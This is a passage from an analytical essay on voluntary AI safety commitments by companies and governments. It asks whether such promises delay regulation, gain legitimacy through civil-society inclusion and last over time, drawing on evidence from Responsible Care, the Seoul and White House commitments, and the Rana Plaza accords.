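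The experiments measured what people wanted shortly after they heard about a programme, not whether any legislature dropped a bill. Also, a promise can hold back a law only if one might otherwise pass. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a mathematical model of a firm, activists who can boycott it, and sometimes a regulator. In the model, the firm regulates itself to forestall public rules when there is an active regulator, and to prevent or end a boycott when there isn't. On this account, the 2023 commitments may have displaced little federal law, because Congress was already unlikely to pass any. The motive to forestall rules should be stronger where regulators and legislatures are active.

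A promise can also make a law easier to pass. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the Seoul signatories had already promised to do. Legislators find it easier to require something that companies have shown they can do, and a company that has publicly promised to do it can't easily argue that it is impossible.

Nor is delay always bad. The model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* has self-regulation saving administrative costs as well as causing delays, and the public may be better off with a cheap promise now than with an expensive law later. Whether it is depends on how much each would achieve. Suppose a promise prevents a share *p* of the yearly harm and a law would prevent a larger share *l*. Without the promise, the law would arrive in *T* years. With it, the law arrives *d* years later than that. If the promise lapses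 when the law arrives, the promise does more harm than good when

(*l* − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *T*.

A promise that prevents 40% of a harm can leave the public worse off if it delays a law that would prevent 80%. If the law was two years away, the promise is worth having only if it delays the law by less than two years. With a three-year delay, the public suffers five years at 60% of the original harm, which equals 3 years of the full harm. Without the promise, it would have suffered two years at 100% and three at 20%, which equals 2.6 years. Someone who looked only at the promise would miss this, because the promise reduces harm from the first day.

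These benefits also depend on the company keeping its promise. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that the savings from self-regulation may be smaller than the benefits of government rules and require a genuine initiative rather than "greenwashing". In the example, keeping only half the promise lowers *p* to 20%, and the promise then does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than eight months.

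There is good support for the claim that voluntary promises can delay or replace law, but much less for the claim that they have done so in AI. The possibility is probably enough for the reply, since people who might lose a law because of a promise have an interest in that promise even before anyone can prove that they will lose it.

### What a government's endorsement adds

A president who announces a company's promise at the White House gives that promise public authority. The companies that signed the accord of September 2026, for example, got the credit that comes with President Trump's approval. Citizens can reasonably ask what their government got for them in return.

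A defender of the companies can answer part of this well by arguing that voters elected the president to make such bargains on their behalf. On this view, the public took part in the accord through him, as it does in a trade agreement, and no union or charity has a better mandate than his.

But officials who were elected to bargain with companies can still bargain badly. Voters can judge this at the next election only if they have the text of the commitments and some account of what the officials asked for. People in other countries can't vote in that election, so they lack even this remedy.

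In this case too, the government is expected to provide a justification, not the company. OpenAI adopted its safety framework the year before the Seoul summit, and no government announced it. At that point, critics could have objected to the framework's thresholds, but they could not have accused officials of making a private deal. The case for consultation is therefore strongest when a promise sets a limit on severe risk, officials present it as public policy, and a legislature might otherwise act. A company's scheme to reward people who report faults meets none of these conditions unless a government announces it, and even then it hardly needs a public hearing.

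### Experiments on including civil society

A government may have a duty to listen to people even if it gains nothing by doing so. Aizenberg and Rimkutė, in *Does diversity matter?*, call it a "fundamental assumption" that stakeholder involvement makes agencies' rules more legitimate. If that means perceived legitimacy, researchers can test it by telling people about decisions made with and without outside participants and asking how legitimate they find them.

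The tests closest to the case of an AI summit concern climate negotiations, which governments conduct a long way from most citizens and where civil society is already well established. In 2011 the UN had accredited 1,490 organisations as observers, and 70% of national delegations included someone from civil society, according to Gampfer, a researcher at ETH Zurich. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three experiments with a large international group of participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

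In one experiment, participants filled five places in their country's delegation to the next climate conference. Most gave two or three places to government and the rest to civil society. The researchers had first told some participants that negotiations should be open and representative, and others that negotiations should be effective. Neither message changed their choices, so people seemed to want civil society there without having either reason particularly in mind.

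In another experiment, participants saw a delegation that someone else had chosen. Half saw only government officials, while the other half saw officials together with an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave similar ratings of how transparent, representative and effective the negotiations would be. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about the same.

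In the last experiment, participants who had rated the mixed delegation learned that only officials would attend from the following year, and their ratings on all three measures fell sharply. Participants who had started with an all-government delegation learned that civil society would join it, and their ratings rose substantially.

So people hardly noticed whether civil society groups were present until they were told that the groups had been added or removed. The study's design may explain part of this, because participants who have just rated a delegation and then hear that one thing about it has changed can easily guess what the researchers want to know. But the pattern is also plausible, since few people have a standard for how many charities belong in a delegation, while anyone can see that removing them is a step backwards.

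Bernauer, Gampfer and Meng (2017) found something similar in China, where few civil society groups are independent of the government. Including these groups, rather than excluding them, improved people's ratings of climate policymaking by 14% for transparency and 24% for how well it represented people. Even groups with limited independence apparently helped, which is worrying because it suggests the public may not see through a consultation held for appearance.

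These studies measure opinions of the process and don't show that inclusion makes an agreement better. *Civil society in global environmental governance* gives a reason to doubt that it does: weak international agreements often result from a lack of political will, which expert information can't supply.

### People mostly judge by the result

People can rate a process highly and still reject its outcome. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) examines how much a government can gain by changing its procedures if people also care about getting their way. It reports 27 experiments in Sweden, followed by one more on a random sample of 1,001 adults.

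In 18 of the experiments, participants read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They said which result they preferred, then learned the result and who had decided it: citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials. In the other nine, the researchers gave each high school class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how the class reached its decision.

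The larger follow-up concerned a local ban on begging, then a live controversy in Sweden. It compared a referendum with a vote by the local council. With the answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the results were:

| | Effect on how fair the process seemed | Effect on acceptance through perceived fairness | Other effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of council vote | 0.123 | 0.057 | −0.034 | 0.024 |
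| Getting the preferred result | 0.258 | 0.121 | 0.295 | 0.416 |

Each additional point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.467 points. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 points, which in turn raised acceptance by 0.057 points (0.123 × 0.467). A small effect in the other direction offset more than half of that gain, leaving 0.024 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance about 17 times as much. It also made the process seem fairer than the referendum did, which suggests that people who complain about a procedure are often unhappy that they lost.

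A referendum is a much bigger concession than any AI company or government has offered. One of the classroom experiments came closer to an ordinary consultation. An expert made the decision about the money, and only some of the 118 students were allowed to discuss the proposal first. The discussion made the process seem fairer, but it raised acceptance by only 0.015, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.177. The margin of error was about 0.08 either way, so the true effect of discussion could have been zero or close to 0.1.

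Cheating had a clearer effect. In another classroom experiment, 210 students voted on what to do with the money. In some classes the organisers made everyone vote again to help the losing side. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in the other classes, the second-largest effect of any procedure in the 27 experiments. This fits Schmidt's view that a bad process does more harm than a good one does good. It also suggests that a government could lose more from a consultation people think it has rigged than it could gain from an honest one.

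Other experiments broadly agree that the outcome affects whether people accept a decision. In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two survey experiments, people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who had wanted something else. Esaiasson and others combined a survey experiment with a real case to study what politicians can do to seem responsive. Listening and explaining helped more than following majority opinion, as long as citizens believed that the politicians had paid attention, which people who had not got their way found hard to believe.

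Fair procedure can still matter. Esaiasson and colleagues studied the acceptance of single decisions, and they acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the long term. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, a survey experiment in four countries, examined whole institutions and found that both procedure and performance mattered. A single promise by an AI company may be more like a decision about begging, while a standing body that sets safety standards for years is more like an international organisation. Involving outsiders could therefore add more legitimacy to a standards body than to a one-page accord.

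### How much of this applies to AI

None of these experiments is about AI. Most Swedes had an opinion on begging, but few people anywhere have one on how a company should protect its model weights, so most people can't feel that they have won or lost. Procedure might then count for more. An earlier study by Earle and Siegrist, which Esaiasson and colleagues discuss, found that procedure made no difference to people's reactions when an issue was important to them, so it may still matter when an issue is unimportant to them. But people who don't care about a safety threshold are also unlikely to find out who helped to set it.

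The biggest difference between the experiments and real consultations is that the public knows so little about who is consulted. Hardly anyone could name a guest at Bletchley Park, whereas in every experiment the researchers told participants how the decision was made or had them go through it. Somebody therefore has to tell the public about the guest list before it can affect perceived legitimacy, and it matters who does. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports a survey experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries on five international organisations. Statements by national governments and civil society groups affected an organisation's perceived legitimacy more than its own statements about itself.

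If that holds for AI, outside groups contribute most to a commitment through what they say about it afterwards. Companies can't count on praise. Twelve guests at Bletchley, for example, issued a critical statement. For companies, this is a risk of inviting people, though groups that don't take part can also criticise.

The results on adding and removing civil society suggest that a government may hurt its public standing more by giving outsiders a seat and later taking it away than by leaving them out from the start. The Bletchley guest list probably did little harm to Britain's standing with the general public, because most people had no earlier, more inclusive AI summit to compare it with. However, ending the Homeland Security board probably did little harm to the American administration's standing either, because the board was new and few people knew about it.

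People also mostly can't see what a safety commitment achieves while it works, such as an epidemic that a company prevented. But everyone would see a serious accident, and the Swedish experiments give little reason to think that a well-run consultation would then protect the company or the government from blame.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls give some idea of the baseline for perceived legitimacy. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reports that about 62% had little or no confidence in the government and 59% had little or none in the companies. Among roughly 1,000 AI experts surveyed separately, the figures were 53% and 55%.

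Pew also found that 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. People answered two years before the security incidents and White House agreements of 2026, so opinion may well have changed.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe also asked about outsiders in an older survey. In 2018, they polled 2,000 American adults on how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the best interests of the public. University researchers ranked highest, with 50% expressing a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, just ahead of the US military at 49%. The question is now dated, since its example of a non-profit was OpenAI.

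Answers to polls like these depend heavily on wording. People can trust professors to build AI without wanting them to police it. They can also want more regulation while doubting that the government would do it well, as many of Pew's respondents evidently did. Neither survey included a question on whether people would trust a company's promise more if a university or a union had helped to write it. But if most people doubt both the companies and the government, an agreement between those two alone starts with very little public trust.

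## What makes a voluntary commitment last

Whether a company complies with a commitment is separate from how long the commitment lasts. A developer could test every model for two years, as promised, and then announce that it will stop. Another could leave the same promise on its website for a decade without running any tests.

When a voluntary commitment is worded precisely and outsiders verify compliance, they can find and recognise a breach, and customers, staff or regulators can then punish the company for it. A company may also keep a promise because leaving the scheme would hurt it, because it expects legislation if it breaks the promise, or because its rivals have promised the same. Most of the evidence on how well these checks and incentives work comes from environmental programmes, which are older than AI commitments and easier to measure.

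### Voluntary programmes as clubs

A chemical company that spends money on cleaner production has trouble proving it. Customers can't see inside the plant, and they have little reason to trust the company's assurances, since it can change its policy at any time. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue that a voluntary programme can solve this problem by working like a club.

Economists call something a club good if its owners can exclude people from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. An uncrowded toll bridge is an example. A voluntary programme's reputation is also a club good, because only members can advertise with it and their doing so doesn't use it up. In return, each member produces something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air. For an AI commitment, the club good would be the credit for having signed, and the public would get safer models.

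A club needs standards for its members, along with outside audits, public disclosure and penalties, which Potoski and Prakash call "swords". Stricter standards make the club's name worth more but discourage some companies from joining. A longer list of members makes the name better known, but once everyone has joined, customers can no longer use it to identify careful companies. Governments that celebrate each new signature on an AI commitment may eventually make the signatures less valuable.

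Programmes that offer members easier treatment by regulators don't necessarily attract more members. In *Government Clubs*, Nash finds that the government-run programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, and attributes this partly to how officials designed the programmes.

Clubs also have a problem with durability. Reputations fade slowly, so once a programme has a good name, its sponsors can quietly weaken the rules and live off the name for a while. Members have the opposite worry. They may spend heavily on equipment that only this programme requires, and then find that the sponsors tighten the rules because leaving has become expensive. Potoski and Prakash describe three ways for sponsors to tie their own hands:

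- They can give outsiders some authority over the rules. An American forestry programme has a review board of 18 independent experts.
- They can require large majorities for changes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) needs the approval of two thirds of the members who helped to develop a standard and three quarters of all voting members.
- They can have another organisation certify the programme itself.

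The Seoul commitments do none of this. Each company writes its own framework and can change it alone, as long as it publicly explains why. The commitments therefore lack one advantage of a club, which is that a single member can't easily rewrite the rules.

Customers who admire a voluntary programme may still not reward its members, because each customer can leave it to others to pay the higher price. Investors may punish a company for staying out but not reward it for joining. An AI company in that position has a reason to sign a commitment but little reason to do more.

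### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash notes that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

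Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

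King and Lenox tested two theories about whether industry self-regulation works in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One predicted that shame, shared values and the exchange of good methods would make members improve faster than other companies. The other predicted that companies would join for the reputation and do little, because nobody would punish them.

King and Lenox used federal data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Membership grew from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and compared that with the plant's actual emissions.

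Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to belong to the association, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50%, so the association could have truthfully cited that figure even though its members lagged.

The evidence that membership did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study didn't measure the programme's effect on worker accidents or emergency planning.

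A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between the firms that chose to join and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of decline.

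Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and the association made independent certification compulsory from 2005. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compares plants before and after the change and reports, in preliminary results, no significant fall in members' emissions relative to those of other plants. This is probably because the auditors certified a company's management system, which can be excellent even if the company uses it to set easy targets.

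Outside audits can still help. Potoski and Prakash report modest environmental improvements from ISO 14001, an audited standard. The chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001, which also covers management systems, and it is unclear why auditing worked better under ISO 14001 than in the chemical industry. But an AI company's auditor will be most useful if the company has promised a result that the auditor can measure.

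The American nuclear industry did better with self-regulation. Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied the industry's safety body, judged the body highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another. It also had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The body twice sent the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that effective programmes generally rely on pressure from non-profits or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

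Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few leading companies, but the AI companies compete fiercely. As in the nuclear industry, one company's accident could damage the others' reputations. That gives them a reason to regulate themselves together, but each may still prefer to let the others pay for it. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem as free riding in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

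Responsible Care has been in force for more than 35 years, and nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). A government that judged AI commitments only by how long they lasted would count a programme like this as a great success, whatever its effect on pollution.

### Cheating, leaving and staying

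Companies can stay in a programme and do little because quietly breaking a promise often hurts them less than keeping it or withdrawing. Suppose a company loses 10 points by keeping a promise and 20 if someone catches it breaking one. It can also withdraw openly and accept the criticism.

| Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of breaking it quietly | Cost of withdrawing openly | Cheapest choice |
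|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6 | Break it quietly |
| 10% | 2 | 15 | Break it quietly |
| 60% | 12 | 6 | Withdraw |
| 60% | 12 | 15 | Keep it |

A heavy penalty for leaving makes a promise look durable, but it doesn't improve compliance if nobody checks. Good verification without such a penalty can lead the company to withdraw. In this example, the company keeps its promise only if it faces both verification and a penalty. A threat of legislation can supply part of the penalty if the company believes that withdrawing would lead to a stricter law.

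A company loses fewer customers by keeping a promise if its competitors keep it too. Its loss from keeping the promise might then fall from 10 points to 4. If withdrawing would mean a loss of 6 points, the company now prefers to stay. When one competitor withdraws, the others again lose more by keeping the promise, and they may withdraw too.

### Scoring the White House commitments

King and Lenox could check chemical companies because federal law required plants to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is one of those industries, so Wang and colleagues had to score the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on what the companies chose to publish.

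The team gathered policies, technical reports and other company documents up to the end of 2024, and wrote criteria for each of the 30 yes-or-no indicators. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had enough resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

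In the published version of October 2025, the average score is 52%, a point lower than in an earlier version. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
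| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The top figure overstates what the companies did, because half of them had no models that produced sound or images and got the points for watermarks automatically. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores depended on what companies had published, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail, so a zero doesn't mean its weights were easy to steal. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to get the point, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves. Some signatories mostly didn't develop their own models and had few weights to protect.

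The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged about 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so time alone is a poor explanation for the gap. Apple, which joined later, had only five months. Wang and colleagues think the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, which is plausible because officials first announced them with those seven companies.

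The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on keeping such commitments. The Forum may have helped them, but its founding companies were already doing most of this work.

The scores measure only public evidence of compliance. Wang's team ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to judge it. A careful company that published little would get a low score, and a company that described good practices but neglected them could get a high one. The team also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms can hide abuse.

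Reporters who looked at the companies' conduct found similar problems with the wording. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, described reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta that excluded "jailbreaks", or ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even these schemes arguably complied because the promise was so vague. The text was more precise about self-replication, which it names as something to test for, and this made it possible to argue about compliance. Stein-Perlman was firmer in his criticism here, as Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it tested for a related ability.

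Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include criteria for whether they have been kept, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists what it has done about each of its commitments. Critics can use such a page to find what to check, but it doesn't prove that the company has kept its promises.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework, and anyone could check whether they had. In the March 2025 version of its list, METR named seven of the twenty signatories as having no framework. IBM and Samsung had documents of other kinds, which leaves eleven companies with a framework a month after the deadline. By December, only Nvidia had left the list of seven, so embarrassment evidently did little to make companies publish once they had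 missed the deadline.

Publishing a framework did not prove that a company had complied. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. METR did not list Meta or xAI among the companies without a framework, but it recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project judged what companies' policies contained. A company could also publish a framework on time but make some of its safeguards depend on what competitors do, a condition absent from the Seoul promise to stop.

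In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google had published a report on the model some weeks after the release, and said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text includes a promise of transparency but no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could find support in it, and no government or court was responsible for deciding who was right.

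### A new government

The White House commitments survived the change of president in January 2025, but Biden's executive order on AI did not. The commitments had created no agency or rule for President Trump to abolish, and Congress has passed no regulations to replace them.

Some of the promises depended on a partner in government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with officials, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium. A new administration can rename, shrink or ignore an institute like this. If officials stop asking for information, a company can stop sending it without announcing that it has withdrawn a promise.

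The change also removed the people with the most interest in compliance. Officials who have stood beside chief executives at a signing have a reason to check later whether the companies kept their commitments, since a failure would embarrass the officials too. Their successors may have a reason not to check, especially if they belong to the other party and have promised different policies.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

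In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was one of the most demanding promises in the industry, but Anthropic withdrew it in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

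Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, it loses its influence over the technology and less careful developers set the pace, so the world may be no safer. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

This argument has some merit, because a pause by a single company would delay dangerous models only if that company was ahead, and Anthropic kept the pledge for roughly that case. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause first. The original pledge was also supposed to withstand competition, since a promise to stop only when stopping is easy adds little to what a company would do anyway.

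Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. Their promise to stop makes no exception for a company that is behind its rivals, but they also let companies change their approach if they explain why in public, which Anthropic did. The commitments formally remained in place, but Anthropic's most important promise under them became weaker.

Anthropic at least withdrew its commitment openly. A company that kept the old wording but ignored it would have looked more reliable until someone found out. Outsiders can criticise an open withdrawal, and other companies can take it into account when they plan.

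### Matching a rival's promise

If competition makes promises fragile, companies can try to make them together. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

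Altman's pledge to match Amodei's makes Amodei's easier to keep, because Anthropic no longer has to fear that only its own staff will lose time to evaluators. Evaluators could also raise the chance of catching a breach, since they might see test results that a company would never publish. But a matching promise can fail along with the original. If OpenAI thought Anthropic gave its evaluators too little access, it could give its own just as little and still claim to have matched Anthropic.

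The pledges are less than three months old. To judge them, outsiders will need to know who chooses the evaluators, what the evaluators may see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes treated a broken public promise as deception. Under its 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead people who act reasonably, and likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

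If a developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the tests for its newest one, the case for enforcing the promise would be fairly clear, because a hospital may well have chosen the product for that reason. A promise to "advance privacy" would be much harder to enforce, because almost anything might count as keeping it. A promise to protect model weights would fall somewhere in between, since few customers choose a chatbot on that basis.

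The law also limits how a company can withdraw a promise. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, promised customers it would not share their personal information, but later rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy. In 2004 the FTC objected that the company had applied the new policy to information collected under the old one. By similar reasoning, an AI company can probably drop a promise about future models if it says so clearly, but it takes a legal risk if it quietly applies weaker rules to customers who bought under the stronger ones.

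A company can be sued over statements it makes outside its advertisements. Nike used press releases and letters to defend the conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian sued it for making false claims. In 2002 the state's supreme court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A voluntary commitment that a company signs at the White House and then cites to customers could raise the same issue.

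The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It normally gets an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations. So a company that breaks a voluntary promise may end up under a binding order that lasts much longer.

This kind of enforcement poses the most risk to companies that make specific promises, and little risk to those that promise nothing or fill their frameworks with exceptions. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise an AI company to use vaguer words.

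### From promise to duty

A law can correct this by requiring the promise. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to publish.

The law does more to make companies follow their commitments than to make those commitments last. A company must follow its framework while the framework is in force, but it still writes the framework itself and can weaken it if it gives reasons. Such a law makes revisions like Anthropic's change of February 2026 public but doesn't forbid them.

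The Seoul text let companies choose to involve no outsiders, and Illinois has removed that choice by adding an audit requirement. If auditors check only that a company has procedures, the result could resemble the chemical industry's after 2005. They could achieve more by checking whether a company had stopped work on a model that crossed its threshold.

Laws can also make the original promise less useful to the companies that made it. When Responsible Care began in 1988, American laws covered 13% of its activities, and by 2002 they covered 75%, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Companies began to distance themselves from the programme because membership no longer set them apart, and the association responded by adding new requirements. As more states legislate, AI companies could similarly let their old commitments lapse, as the White House text allows once similar regulations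 are in force, or promise something the law does not yet require.

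## Whether wider inclusion makes commitments last longer

AI companies can quietly let old promises lapse if nobody outside keeps track of them. People who took part in the original talks might do so, because they know what the companies agreed to and may feel some responsibility for it. The last two steps of the argument for inclusion depend on something like this. They hold that breaking a commitment does a company more harm if people accept the commitment as rightful, and that the prospect of this harm makes the commitment last. Most of the evidence covers only who took part and what the companies did afterwards, so it can't show whether legitimacy affected the result.

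### How outsiders could help

The most careful account of the links comes from Beisheim and Dingwerth (2008), in *Procedural Legitimacy and Private Transnational Governance*. They studied schemes in which companies and non-profits, rather than governments, write rules for firms in several countries, and they suggested three ways in which a fair process could make firms follow the rules:

- Ownership: people who help to negotiate a rule grow attached to it and become more willing to bear its costs.
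- Persuasion: people who argue about a rule at length may come to think it is right.
- Social control: if the process is open, members and the public can "blame and shame" a firm that breaks the rules.

Ownership is a weak reason to invite outsiders to AI talks, because the firms that must keep the promise are the ones that need to feel attached to it, and AI companies already take part. Persuasion does need outsiders, at least if they have arguments that the companies haven't heard. Social control needs them too, but Beisheim and Dingwerth point out that it can work through people who never took part, as long as they can see what is going on. They concluded that inclusion and discussion mostly help a scheme gain legitimacy, while openness and accountability help it keep that legitimacy. Giving outsiders a right to see test results may therefore do more to make commitments last than including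 them in the talks.

Unlike outsiders, participants can press for renewal when a commitment is about to expire, and they can resign in protest. Resigning puts pressure on the companies or the government only if they wanted the credibility that the participant gave them, and each participant can do it only once.

Outside groups also need money to keep checking whether a commitment is being met, and the commitment can outlast them. In April 2025 the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), under which governments and companies disclose payments for oil, gas and minerals, surveyed 123 people from civil society. EITI's *Civil society at a crossroads* reports that funding cuts and political pressure were weakening their outreach and anti-corruption work.

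### How it could backfire

Beisheim and Dingwerth also list ways wide participation can go wrong. People who start from different assumptions may learn only how deeply they disagree. A group under pressure to reach consensus may settle for a text that nobody objects to. Or the organisers may invite only people willing to compromise, so the meeting looks inclusive but leaves out the sharpest critics.

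If outsiders win a stricter text, some companies may refuse to sign it. Suppose 20 developers pose equal risk, and all would sign a weak text that cuts each one's risk by 10%. A strict text that cuts each signer's risk by 30% would reduce total risk by 12% if eight developers signed, but by only 9% if six did, which is less than the weak text would achieve. The strict text would reduce total risk even less if the most dangerous developers were the ones who refused.

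A company can also sign and leave later, or stay and blame the outsiders for every delay. Most of this has happened in one industry or another.

### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Claeson (2015) notes that fires and collapses had killed more than 1,800 of the country's garment workers since 2005, in factories that big clothing brands had audited and certified. Western companies then set up two programmes to make their suppliers' factories safe. The programmes are the best comparison available because they began within weeks of each other, covered the same industry in the same country, and were both meant to last five years.

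Global and Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety together with the brands. The unions held half the votes on its steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, and could take a brand to binding arbitration. Four labour rights groups signed as witnesses. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which included Walmart, Gap and Target, was an agreement among companies. It had some independent directors and a helpline for workers, but no union was a party to it. The Alliance also described its terms as legally binding, although in practice only other companies could enforce them against a member.

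| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Companies |
| Companies | Over 200 | Just under 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Penalty for a company that broke the terms | Arbitration, which unions could start | Expulsion by the other members |
| Repairs finished, by its own count | About 85% in mid-2018 | 93% at the end of 2018 |
| End of the original programme | 2018 | 2018 |
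| Successors | Further binding agreements with unions, now also in Pakistan | A voluntary body run by brands |

Some factories supplied both groups of companies, so the factory counts overlap. NYU Stern (2017) put the joint total at 2,256 factories with 3.2 million workers, about 63% of all workers in export factories. Many of the rest worked for subcontractors, and NYU researchers found unsafe conditions in many subcontracting factories that neither programme covered. They estimated, very roughly, that closing the remaining gaps would cost $1.2 billion. Union participation didn't bring these factories into the programmes, because both covered only factories that their members acknowledged as suppliers.

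The Alliance, the programme without unions, did about as well on repairs as the one with them. Its small lead means little because the figures are self-reported and come from different months, but its company-led inspections did not fail.

The Accord's supporters can argue that it saved lives. In a progress report, its witness signatories, including Maquila Solidarity Network, wrote that in four years nobody had died from a fire, electrical or structural hazard in an Accord factory with a repair plan. The witnesses were hardly neutral, and their claim did not cover boilers, which the Accord had not been inspecting. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at an Accord factory and killed more than ten people. The Accord later added boilers to its inspections.

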